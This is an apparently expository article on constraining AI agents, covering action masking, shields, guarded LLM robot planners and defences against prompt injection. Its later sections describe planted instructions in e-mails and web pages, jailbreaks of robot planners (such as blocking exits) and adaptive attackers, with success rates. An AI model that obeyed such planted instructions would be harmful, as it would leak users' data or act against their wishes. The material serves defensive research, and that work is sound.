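Whether a move in a game is legal, or a robot's action is safe, usually depends on the state of the world, while the validity of a piece of JSON depends only on its text and the schema. A player can buy an item only with enough gold, and a robot can put a plate in a dishwasher only if the door is open. When designers train an agent, a program that chooses actions and learns by trial and error from rewards, they can remove the forbidden actions from its options at each step, which is called action masking. They can also leave those actions available and subtract points whenever the agent picks one, so that it learns to avoid them. Forbidden actions can greatly outnumber legal ones. One agent for the video game Dota 2 had 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment.

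### How a mask changes the learning signal

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, here called A to D. The network gives each action a score of 1.0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. The agent picks A and earns a reward of 1. The policy gradient, a common training method, then raises A's score in proportion to 1 minus A's probability and lowers each other action's score in proportion to that action's probability.

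If C is illegal, the software replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying softmax. C's probability becomes practically zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each.

| | A (chosen) | B | C (illegal) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score, no mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
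| Change in score, mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked updates are the correct gradient for the masked agent, so ordinary training methods still work. But the zero in the last row means the agent learns nothing about C from this step. An unmasked agent can learn about C from a penalty. If it picked C and lost a point, the same formula would lower C's score by 0.75 and raise each of the others by 0.25. The agent has to break the rule to learn this way, and it may have to break it many times if C is illegal in some situations and legal in others.

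### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to base. Each game lasted at most 200 steps, and training lasted 500,000 steps. At each step the agent had to choose the square of the unit it would command, and it usually had only two units. A random choice would find one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

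Some agents trained with a mask on this choice and on the choice of attack target. Others trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The mask did not cover every part of a command, so masked agents could still send a worker in an impossible direction. These are averages over four training runs:

| Map | Best score with any penalty | Score with mask | Share of training needed with mask | Score after removing mask | Invalid unit choices per game after removing mask |
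|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 9% | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 11% | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 18% | 17.4 | 150 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as the mask but took longer. With a penalty of 1, the agent scored no points, probably because the penalty discouraged it from trying anything new. No penalty worked on the larger maps. With penalties of 0.01 or 0.1, the agents had almost entirely stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training but harvested almost nothing, so measuring only rule-breaking would have made the training look successful.

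The mask's effect on learning also matters. In a variant that Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, the agent chose actions with the mask but learned as if there were no mask. Its results were mostly as good, but its behaviour changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to master the task.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the trouble with unmasked training. An agent might have to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. Descending is impossible everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. The network uses the same weights at the staircase, so descending becomes less likely there too, before the agent has ever reached it. For a simplified network, they prove an upper limit on this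 probability that shrinks exponentially as the updates accumulate. This can happen without an explicit penalty, as long as the invalid action does worse than a valid one, though a penalty would widen the difference.

The effect appeared in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending when standing on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for over 100 million. The best type of network eventually recovered and scored 43.9, compared with 45.6 with a mask. In this game, the main drawback of omitting the mask was longer training.

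### Removing the mask after training

The last two columns of the table show agents that trained with the mask and then played without it. They still harvested resources, and on the three larger maps they did far better than any penalised agent, though they chose invalid units in most steps of a game on those maps. A random player on the 24×24 map would choose an invalid unit in about 199 of 200 steps, so an agent that did so 150 times had learned something. Most likely, the rewards for commanding the right units had raised those units' scores above the rest, giving the agent a preference for useful actions that only partly overlaps with the rule.

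The overlap can disappear where legality changes more from moment to moment. In Craftax, the agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with a mask fell from 45.6 points to −0.9 when the mask was removed. In a simpler game about opening doors, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.3. The network's internal activity was very similar in situations where an action was valid and where it was invalid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more. This suggests that the network had not learned to tell these situations apart, which training did not require because the mask always blocked invalid actions.

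An agent trained behind a constraint therefore learns to do its task with the constraint in place, but may learn little of the rule. Designers who want it to learn the rule as well have to train it for that separately. Zabounidis and colleagues added a small classifier that learned to predict which actions were valid while the true mask remained on. With these predictions as the mask, the Craftax agent scored 43.2. The classifier was about 99% accurate, which is enough to play well, but a learned mask is not a hard constraint because its mistakes let illegal actions through or block legal ones.

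### Shields that look ahead

An action can be legal now and still make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The paper proposes a shield, a program between the agent and its environment that blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

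The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and supplies a simplified model of what can happen after each action. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the shield and the environment, and finds every position from which the shield can prevent a violation whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its outcomes in the model lead to such positions. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions, as a mask does, or let the agent choose and replace the choice only if it is unsafe.

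One of their examples is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step", most of the rule is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

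The last part means that if the valve is closed now and open one second later, it must stay open for the next two seconds. A matching clause covers closing.

Suppose the level is 97 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. A mask that checked only the next second would allow this, because the level would then be at most 99. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 103. Opening is safe only if the level plus 3 × 2 litres stays below 100, so in whole litres the shield blocks opening above 93. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 × 1 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or more.

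Alshiekh and colleagues' software built this shield in under a second. They also trained agents to drive a simulated car around a block. The unshielded agent lost points for each crash but was still crashing at the end. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In a small grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the top score, but a shielded agent did.

The guarantee holds however the agent learns and whatever it has learned, provided the model covers everything the real environment can do. If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The construction gives no guarantee in such a case, and counts any event outside the model as a win for the shield. The shield also needs accurate readings of the water level. The model can otherwise be very rough. The tank model, for example, leaves out energy use,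 which is what the agent is meant to learn.

Like a mask, a shield has to stay on after training. If the agent loses points for each choice the shield replaces, it learns to make fewer unsafe choices, but it may still make some. If it instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, it has no reason to avoid unsafe choices.

### Shields around language models that plan for robots

Some robots now use a language model to turn a request into a list of actions, such as going to a room or picking up a tool. Fine-tuning has taught these models to refuse many harmful requests, but prompts designed to get round that training, called jailbreaks, often succeed. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a planner based on GPT-4o with seven kinds of harmful task, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Direct requests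 succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for jailbreaks from an automated tool.

Their system, RoboGuard, puts a shield after the planner. The designer writes general rules in English, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic constraints about the places and objects on it. An ordinary program then checks the proposed plan and replaces it if it breaks a constraint. RoboGuard cut the success rate of the same jailbreaks to 2.3%, and the robot still completed every safe task. Attackers who had access to the guarded robot's internal state and could develop their prompts against it succeeded 5.2% of the time.

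Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. The remaining failures arose because the constraints were wrong or missing. In some tests, for example, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing the constraints, the success rate of attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also relies on the robot's map, so it cannot write a constraint about a person the robot has not yet detected. Although the checking is exact, the constraints depend on a trained model's judgement and on the robot's perception.

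*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint while the language model writes the plan. A grammar mask like those used for JSON ensures that each action has a valid name and valid objects. A second finite-state machine reads whole actions and tracks what the robot is holding, which containers are open and which goals it has met. If the dishwasher is closed, putting a plate in it gets a probability of zero, so the plan must include opening the door first. As in SHIM, the software also weights the allowed options by an estimate of *h*, the probability of reaching a valid ending.

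For a typical task, combining the two machines would take 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, while keeping them separate takes 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. Building the separate machines takes about three seconds per task, and the model then writes as fast as it does without constraints.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on two sets of simulated household tasks:

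| | VirtualHome: goal reached | VirtualHome: plan runs | BEHAVIOR: goal reached | BEHAVIOR: plan runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% | 10% | 16% |
| Model with grammar mask only | 1.4% | 97.3% | 12% | 20% |
| Search without a language model | 83.8% | 93.1% | 31% | 77% |
| Meta-Ctrl | 90.4% | 97.7% | 34% | 89% |

With only the grammar mask, the model tended to write the shortest valid plan, which ran without errors on VirtualHome but achieved nothing. Like the penalised game agents, it followed the rules without completing the task. A simple search through the allowed actions, with no language model, reached 83.8% of the VirtualHome goals (third row), which shows that much of Meta-Ctrl's success comes from its formal description of the task.

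Needing that description is also Meta-Ctrl's main drawback. VirtualHome's prompts contain enough information to derive 82% of the conditions that actions must meet, but BEHAVIOR's contain only 24%. For BEHAVIOR, the researchers had to add facts from the benchmark's public catalogue of objects and some general rules. The resulting description was too strict and rejected 17 of the benchmark's 100 reference plans. When Meta-Ctrl finds no valid plan for a task, it uses the grammar mask alone, which doesn't guarantee that preconditions are met. A larger model without constraints can do much better when the description is incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 84% of the BEHAVIOR goals, compared with Meta-Ctrl's 34%. On VirtualHome, however, Meta-Ctrl narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 87.9%.

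Yidou-Weng and colleagues tried three tasks 20 times each on a real robot arm. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with 3 of the unconstrained model's, and the robot completed 51 tasks with Meta-Ctrl and 2 with the unconstrained model. Four of Meta-Ctrl's nine failures came from perception and five from carrying out the movements. The finite-state machine's starting state comes from the cameras, so a valid plan can still fail if a closed door is detected as open.

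Exact enforcement is harder when a model outputs movements directly and their results are uncertain. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot searching for an apple. Without intervention, the robot kept repeating failed moves and never arrived, with a safety cost of 23. A method that checked only the next movement ended the attempt early, with a safety cost of 3. The paper's method, which also estimates whether a movement leaves a safe way to finish, reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. Across six test settings, it lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with little change in how often the robot succeeded. It gives no hard guarantee, partly because it reconsiders a movement only when an alarm goes off, and the alarm can miss a dead end. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026)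 also uses a formal rule as a guide, scoring several proposed movements by their likely progress through a finite-state machine and choosing the best. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) instead makes the smallest change to the model's action probabilities that achieves a chosen level of compliance with a temporal-logic rule.

Designers can also use formal rules in training. *EvoPlan* (2026), which puts a shield around its own robot planner, describes SafeGen-LLM, a system that trains language models with rewards from a formal checker. The checker distinguishes badly formatted plans, unmet preconditions, safety violations and missed goals, so the model gets more information than it would from a single penalty for failure. The checker's rules can be as precise as a shield's, but the training only makes violations less likely unless a checker also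 screens the finished plans.

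## Separating instructions from data inside the model

Language-model agents read e-mails, web pages and files that strangers may have written. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger plants an instruction in this material, hoping the model will follow it. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks for an explanation of the terms in a text about biodiversity, and the text ends with a request to append the sentence "The season that comes after autumn is winter." Three models, all trained to resist planted instructions, explained biodiversity, but two also added the sentence about winter. If an agent can send e-mails or make payments, a stranger can plant an instruction to do those instead.

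A grammar mask or a check on the answer's wording would not catch the sentence about winter. The sentence is wrong only because the request for it came from the text rather than the user. To avoid the mistake, the model has to treat the same words differently depending on their source.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that the rest of the network works on. An ordinary model has one embedding for each token in its vocabulary, so the word "append" starts out as the same numbers whether the user typed it or a web page contained it. Attention, the operation by which each position in the text draws information from earlier positions, does not add a mark either. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the lists of numbers at two positions and *d* is their length, the strength of the connection depends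 on

score(*i*, *j*) = *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. (The formula leaves out some learned multiplications.) Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need* that the formula has no term for where either token came from.

Chat systems place special marker tokens around the user's message and around the results of tools such as web search, but the markers are part of the same sequence as everything else. The network has to infer which marker applies to a word hundreds of tokens later, and it has to learn in training what the marker implies. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary computers, which can block some attacks that insert code as data by separating executable from non-executable memory. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence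 Models* (2026) argues that without some enforced separation, it is mathematically impossible to prevent prompt injection perfectly, though this leaves open how rare training can make the failures.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Eric Wallace and others proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions and trains the model to follow the higher source when two conflict. OpenAI's version puts the system message first, then the developer of the application, then the user, then the results of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source *i*. Starting from the highest source,

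*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if this contains at least one response, and *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message requires JSON, the user asks for the word "kiwi" to appear, and a web page contains an instruction to reply in plain prose. The system message limits the model to JSON responses, and the user's request limits it further to those that contain "kiwi". None of these responses would also satisfy the web page's instruction, so the model should ignore that instruction.

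However, the rule applies only when instructions conflict. A request to add a sentence about winter is compatible with a request to explain biodiversity, so a model that applied the rule literally would add the sentence. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, distinguish the hierarchy from a stricter policy, instruction–data separation, under which a model may read and reason about untrusted text but must not follow any instruction in it. This policy would prevent the model from adding the sentence about winter, but it is unsuitable when a user wants the model to follow the installation steps in a downloaded file.

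No program can work out the sets *C*ᵢ for arbitrary English instructions, so OpenAI trains the rule into its models. Guo and colleagues released a collection of tasks for this training in March 2026. Each task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The grader checks only whether the response follows the high-priority instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, so it stays valid whatever text fills the slot. During training, a second language model writes a message for the slot, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning uses the grader's scores as rewards. Because the second model attacks the latest version of the model being trained, the attacks get harder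 as that model improves.

A model could also earn these rewards by refusing any request that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks count a refusal as a failure because the request looks forbidden but is allowed, for example when the instructions state that the password is not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Although a program could grade each task exactly, the researchers still had to choose the set of tasks carefully to specify the behaviour they wanted.

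Training GPT-5-Mini on the full collection raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also improved on kinds of conflict that Python cannot grade and that the training tasks did not include. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with cash bounties for success. Robustness against these attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33 on the original). Scores in science and mathematics barely changed. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 46% to 40%.

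The score on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed throughout training.

The hierarchy also has very few levels. In a group chat, administrators and ordinary members may all count as "the user". *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with up to 12 numbered levels of authority and no disguised or hostile instructions. A response passed only if it satisfied every instruction that should have taken priority. The best models scored below 50%, and GPT-5.4 scored about 40%. Writing the levels in a different notation lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. Once the conflicting instructions are known, a program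 can find the one with the highest authority without error, and the benchmark computes its answers this way. The trained model is still needed to recognise conflicts in free text, which is harder.

### Feedback on whole responses or on single tokens

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trains the stricter policy with direct preference optimization. It puts untrusted text in a message type of its own. To make a training example, software takes an instruction with its accompanying data and plants a second instruction at a random place in the data. The original model then writes two responses separately, one to the real instruction with clean data and one to the planted instruction. Training prefers the first by minimising

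loss = −log σ(*b* × [log(new(good)/old(good)) − log(new(bad)/old(bad))])

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. New is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response to the text with the planted instruction, and old is the probability that the original model gives to the same response. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one.

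Peng and colleagues see a weakness in judging each response as a whole. A response that explains biodiversity and then adds the sentence about winter is mostly good and partly bad. The training pairs contain no such mixed responses, and the preference label does not show which words were at fault.

Their own method, SecOPD, was published in August 2026 and gives feedback on each token. The model in training first writes a response to text that contains a planted instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the clean text, without the planted instruction, and computes how probable it finds each token of that response. The feedback on a token is

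*A* = log old(token | clean text, response so far) − log new(token | attacked text, response so far)

and training makes tokens with a positive *A* more likely and tokens with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model has explained biodiversity and goes on to write "The season that comes after autumn is winter." With the planted request in view, it might give "season" a probability of 0.9. The frozen copy has no reason to expect a remark about seasons and might give it 0.0001, so *A* is log(0.0001/0.9), or about −9.1. For "winter", both might give 0.99, because the words just before it make it obvious, and *A* is then zero. The correction falls on the point where the response leaves the user's task, and the explanation of biodiversity is largely unaffected. This needs no judge or reward model, but it works only in training, where the developers planted the instruction themselves and still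 have the clean text.

Peng and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-weight model. The three defended versions were trained on the same 19,000 examples. One used ordinary reinforcement learning, with another language model judging whether each whole response followed the planted instruction. The fixed test tried six standard attacks on each example and counted the attacker as successful if any worked. The adaptive test used PISmith, an existing method, to train a separate attacker against each version by reinforcement learning. Each attacker had ten attempts per example.

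| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

Meta-SecAlign prevented about seven in ten of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but hardly any of those from an attacker that had learned from its responses. On its own, a second fixed test, in which the models worked as agents with tools, would not have shown the difference between the two main methods, since attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% against SecOPD.

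*LocalAlign* (2026) attributes Meta-SecAlign's weakness to its training examples, which come from templates or manual designs, and recommends harder ones. But SecOPD was trained on similarly simple examples, so the training signal must matter a good deal. Part of the improvement may come from training the model on its own responses, which was also done in the version with a judge. The further drop from 61.2% to 9.0% came with feedback on individual tokens, though the judge's mistakes could account for some of it.

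### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test measures resistance to known attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for the inputs on which a particular model's training has had the least effect. Even ideal penalised training can leave some attacks that often succeed.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would follow planted instructions to misuse a tool. With no added defence and a medium amount of reasoning, it followed none of the instructions in a fixed set, but it followed 97% of those from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer commercial model, the figure rose from 0% to 36%. A developer who ran only the fixed test would have concluded that neither model needed more protection.

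An adaptive test can also underestimate how often attacks succeed, because an attacker that learns from rewards makes little progress if it almost never succeeds. An attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained directly against their defence succeeded in 3.2% of training attempts and had a 3% success rate in the test. Another attacker, trained against a Meta-SecAlign version of the same model that was easier to fool, reached 10% against their defence. Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD with an attacker trained against SecOPD itself, so the 9.0% success rate may be too low for the same reason.

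### Marking data by rotating its embeddings

Designers can also give the network the information that ordinary embeddings lack. Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, which Tong Wu and others proposed in 2024, adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding according to its role. Zverev and colleagues' design, ASIDE, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens as they are. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and changes every pair in the same way:

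(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁)

If a word's embedding were just (3, 1), the word would enter the network as (3, 1) in an instruction and as (−1, 3) in data. The two versions have the same length, √10, and are perpendicular, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation preserves relations among data tokens. For example, the dot product of (3, 1) and (2, 4) is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, and that of their rotated versions, (−1, 3) and (−4, 2), is also 4 + 6 = 10. The network can therefore reuse much of what it learned about words in pretraining. The rotation adds no weights. The software that assembles the prompt decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing written in an e-mail can switch the rotation off.

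To isolate the effect of the architecture, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, in three versions: with the ordinary architecture, with ISE and with ASIDE. All three versions were trained on the same 51,800 examples of everyday instructions and answers, using the same procedure and settings chosen from the same range. The ordinary version was a reasonable baseline because it had marker tokens around instructions and data and a prompt that explained which was which. None of the examples contained a planted instruction, but the models could still learn the distinction because the right answer always followed the instructions in the unrotated text and used the rotated text as material.

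To measure separation, the researchers placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case but not in the second. ASIDE raised every model's score, by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B, from 68.7% to 81.0%) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). ISE did not consistently raise scores, and Qwen3 8B's score fell from 45.3% to 34.7%. ASIDE mostly had little effect on utility, but Mistral 7B dropped from 45.0% to 25.3% on one of the two utility measures.

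ASIDE also made fixed attacks less successful. These are averages over the six models:

| Where the planted instruction was | Ordinary | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In e-mails, web pages and other text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| In computer code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| After the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

The averages combine very different results from different models. In the last row, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the average for the other four models fell only from about 50% to 49%. When users tried to override the system's instructions directly, ASIDE lowered their success rate by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by less than three on another and not at all on a fourth.

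Further tests help to explain why the rotation did better than ISE's added numbers. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity whether a token belonged to an instruction or to data. In Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary architecture, the classifiers became reliable only after several layers. With ISE, their accuracy was perfect at the first layer but fell to about the ordinary level in later layers, while with ASIDE it stayed high throughout. When the researchers left the embeddings of planted instructions unrotated in an otherwise unchanged ASIDE model, the model followed nearly twice as many of them, which shows that the rotation affected its behaviour.

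ASIDE is nonetheless an inductive bias. The rotation is fixed and always applied, but it only marks the data. Later layers process rotated and unrotated tokens together with the same weights, and nothing in the design stops a rotated instruction from influencing the answer. How the network uses the mark depends on fine-tuning. Zhang, Huang and Gu reached the same view of their own design, which adds source labels to the embeddings and a learned, source-dependent term to the attention score. They found labels alone insufficient and fine-tuned in two stages, first to teach the model what the labels mean and then to resist planted instructions.

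Relying on fine-tuning in this way can damage a model's other skills. In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model that reasons before answering and uses tools. They tried several training recipes, and the best version cut the success of fixed attacks in plain text from 71.3% to 8.7%. But it completed only 9 of 95 agent tasks (9.5%), compared with 63% for the original model. Attacks on the agent never succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent rarely managed to act. The drop in completed tasks was largely due to the rotation. In two other runs with the same data and a lighter form of fine-tuning, the model completed 64.2% of the tasks without rotation and 8.4% with it. The best version usually failed before it had called any tool, when it had no rotated text to read, so learning to handle rotated data seems to have damaged its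 other skills. More varied training data might prevent this.

The original study of ASIDE used only fixed attacks. Shilov and colleagues' main adaptive tests cover Meta-SecAlign's training recipe and their own defence but not ASIDE, so ASIDE's resistance to adaptive attacks remains uncertain.

### Limiting attention to untrusted text

Shilov and colleagues' defence acts directly on the model's attention. Each layer of a model has dozens of attention heads, which draw information from the text separately. The defence gives each head a gate for each source of text, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention to text from that source. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the shares become 0.5/0.55 and 0.05/0.55,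 or 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can summarise it.

The software determines which text counts as untrusted, but training sets the gates, using preference pairs like those in Meta-SecAlign. The model's original weights don't change. For GPT-OSS-20B, training sets 18,432 gate values, compared with 38 million added weights in the version trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe.

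| GPT-OSS-20B | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack using only the model's responses | Adaptive attack with full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0% | 97% | 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign's recipe | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Learned gates | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The gates helped a great deal against an attacker who could only observe responses, although the 10% rose to as much as 36% when the model reasoned less. An attacker with full access and a large computing budget still succeeded on 90% of examples, but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate as without the gates.

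Changing so few numbers also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Meta-SecAlign's training data consist of single exchanges with one real instruction each. When Shilov and colleagues gave its 70-billion-weight version a hard multiple-choice test with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 16.1%, often because it answered one of the examples instead of the final question. The original model scored 56.3% without gates and 54.8% with them. In one conversation, the Meta-SecAlign model described Thai food. Two questions later, when the user asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, it was still giving a recipe for pad thai.

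The researchers also tried the gates without any training, using one fixed value for all the heads. These are the results on agent tasks with planted instructions:

| Weight on untrusted text relative to other text | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.095 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.036 | 22.6% | under 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

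If the designers lowered the fixed weight to zero, an untrusted web page could not affect the answer. That would be a hard constraint, but the model could not summarise the page either. A planted instruction reaches the answer through the same connections as the facts the user wants, so a gate that lets the facts through can also let the instruction through. Training, with or without special wiring, can make the model much less likely to follow the instruction but cannot guarantee that it won't. A guarantee has to come from controls outside the model that limit what a misled agent can do.

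## Blocking an agent's tool calls by tracking where data came from

A language-model agent is a model connected to software that can act for a user through functions called tools, for example by reading a mailbox or making a payment. The software lists the tools in the prompt, and the model replies with either ordinary text or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, such as the recipient and body of an e-mail. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

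The model only produces text. A planted instruction may lead it to request that the user's mail be sent to a stranger, but the mail is sent only if the software carries out the request. Designers can therefore prevent the harm while assuming that attackers will sometimes fool the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares this approach to that of an operating system, which treats every program as untrusted and limits what each one can access.

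The software then has to tell harmful calls from wanted ones, even though the two can look the same. For example, the user may have asked the agent to send a document to an outside address. Information-flow control allows or blocks an action based on where its data came from. Software labels the data, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before acting. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of this method in 1976, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

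### Labels and the check before each call

Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Summarise my e-mails and send the summary to my manager." Her inbox holds two e-mails. Ben wrote one and copied in the manager. The other is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send Ben's e-mail to the stranger's address.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data come from a trusted source, and the other lists the people who may read them. When the software combines *x* and *y*, the result gets

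trust = trusted if *x* and *y* are both trusted, and untrusted otherwise

readers = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The conversation so far, called the context, has labels too:

| | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted | anyone |
| Ben's e-mail | untrusted | Ana, Ben, manager |
| Stranger's e-mail | untrusted | Ana, stranger |
| Context containing all three | untrusted | Ana |

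Nobody can reliably trace which part of a prompt influenced which word of a model's answer. FIDES therefore gives everything the model writes, including tool calls, the labels of the whole context.

Before each call, an ordinary program compares these labels with a policy for the tool. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the policy allowed an e-mail to be sent if either the model had requested the call in a trusted context, or every recipient was already permitted to read the contents and the message contained no untrusted link. Links were restricted because they can carry private data to whoever runs the website. Riskier tools, such as those for making payments or changing a password, always required a trusted context.

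If the stranger's e-mail leads the model to request a call that would send Ben's e-mail to the stranger, the program blocks the call because the context is untrusted and the stranger is not a permitted reader. But with these labels alone, the program would also block the intended task of sending the summary to the manager, because the manager is not a permitted reader of the combined text.

### Keeping the e-mails out of the planner's sight

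FIDES gets round this by hiding the e-mails from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns something with stricter labels than the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to other tools. One of these tools is a second language model, which has no tools of its own. Ana's task then takes three calls:

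1. `read_emails(number=2)`, whose result the software stores as `#read_emails_0`
2. `query_llm(prompt="Summarise", input=#read_emails_0)`, whose result it stores as `#query_llm_0`
3. `send_email(to=manager, message=#query_llm_0)`

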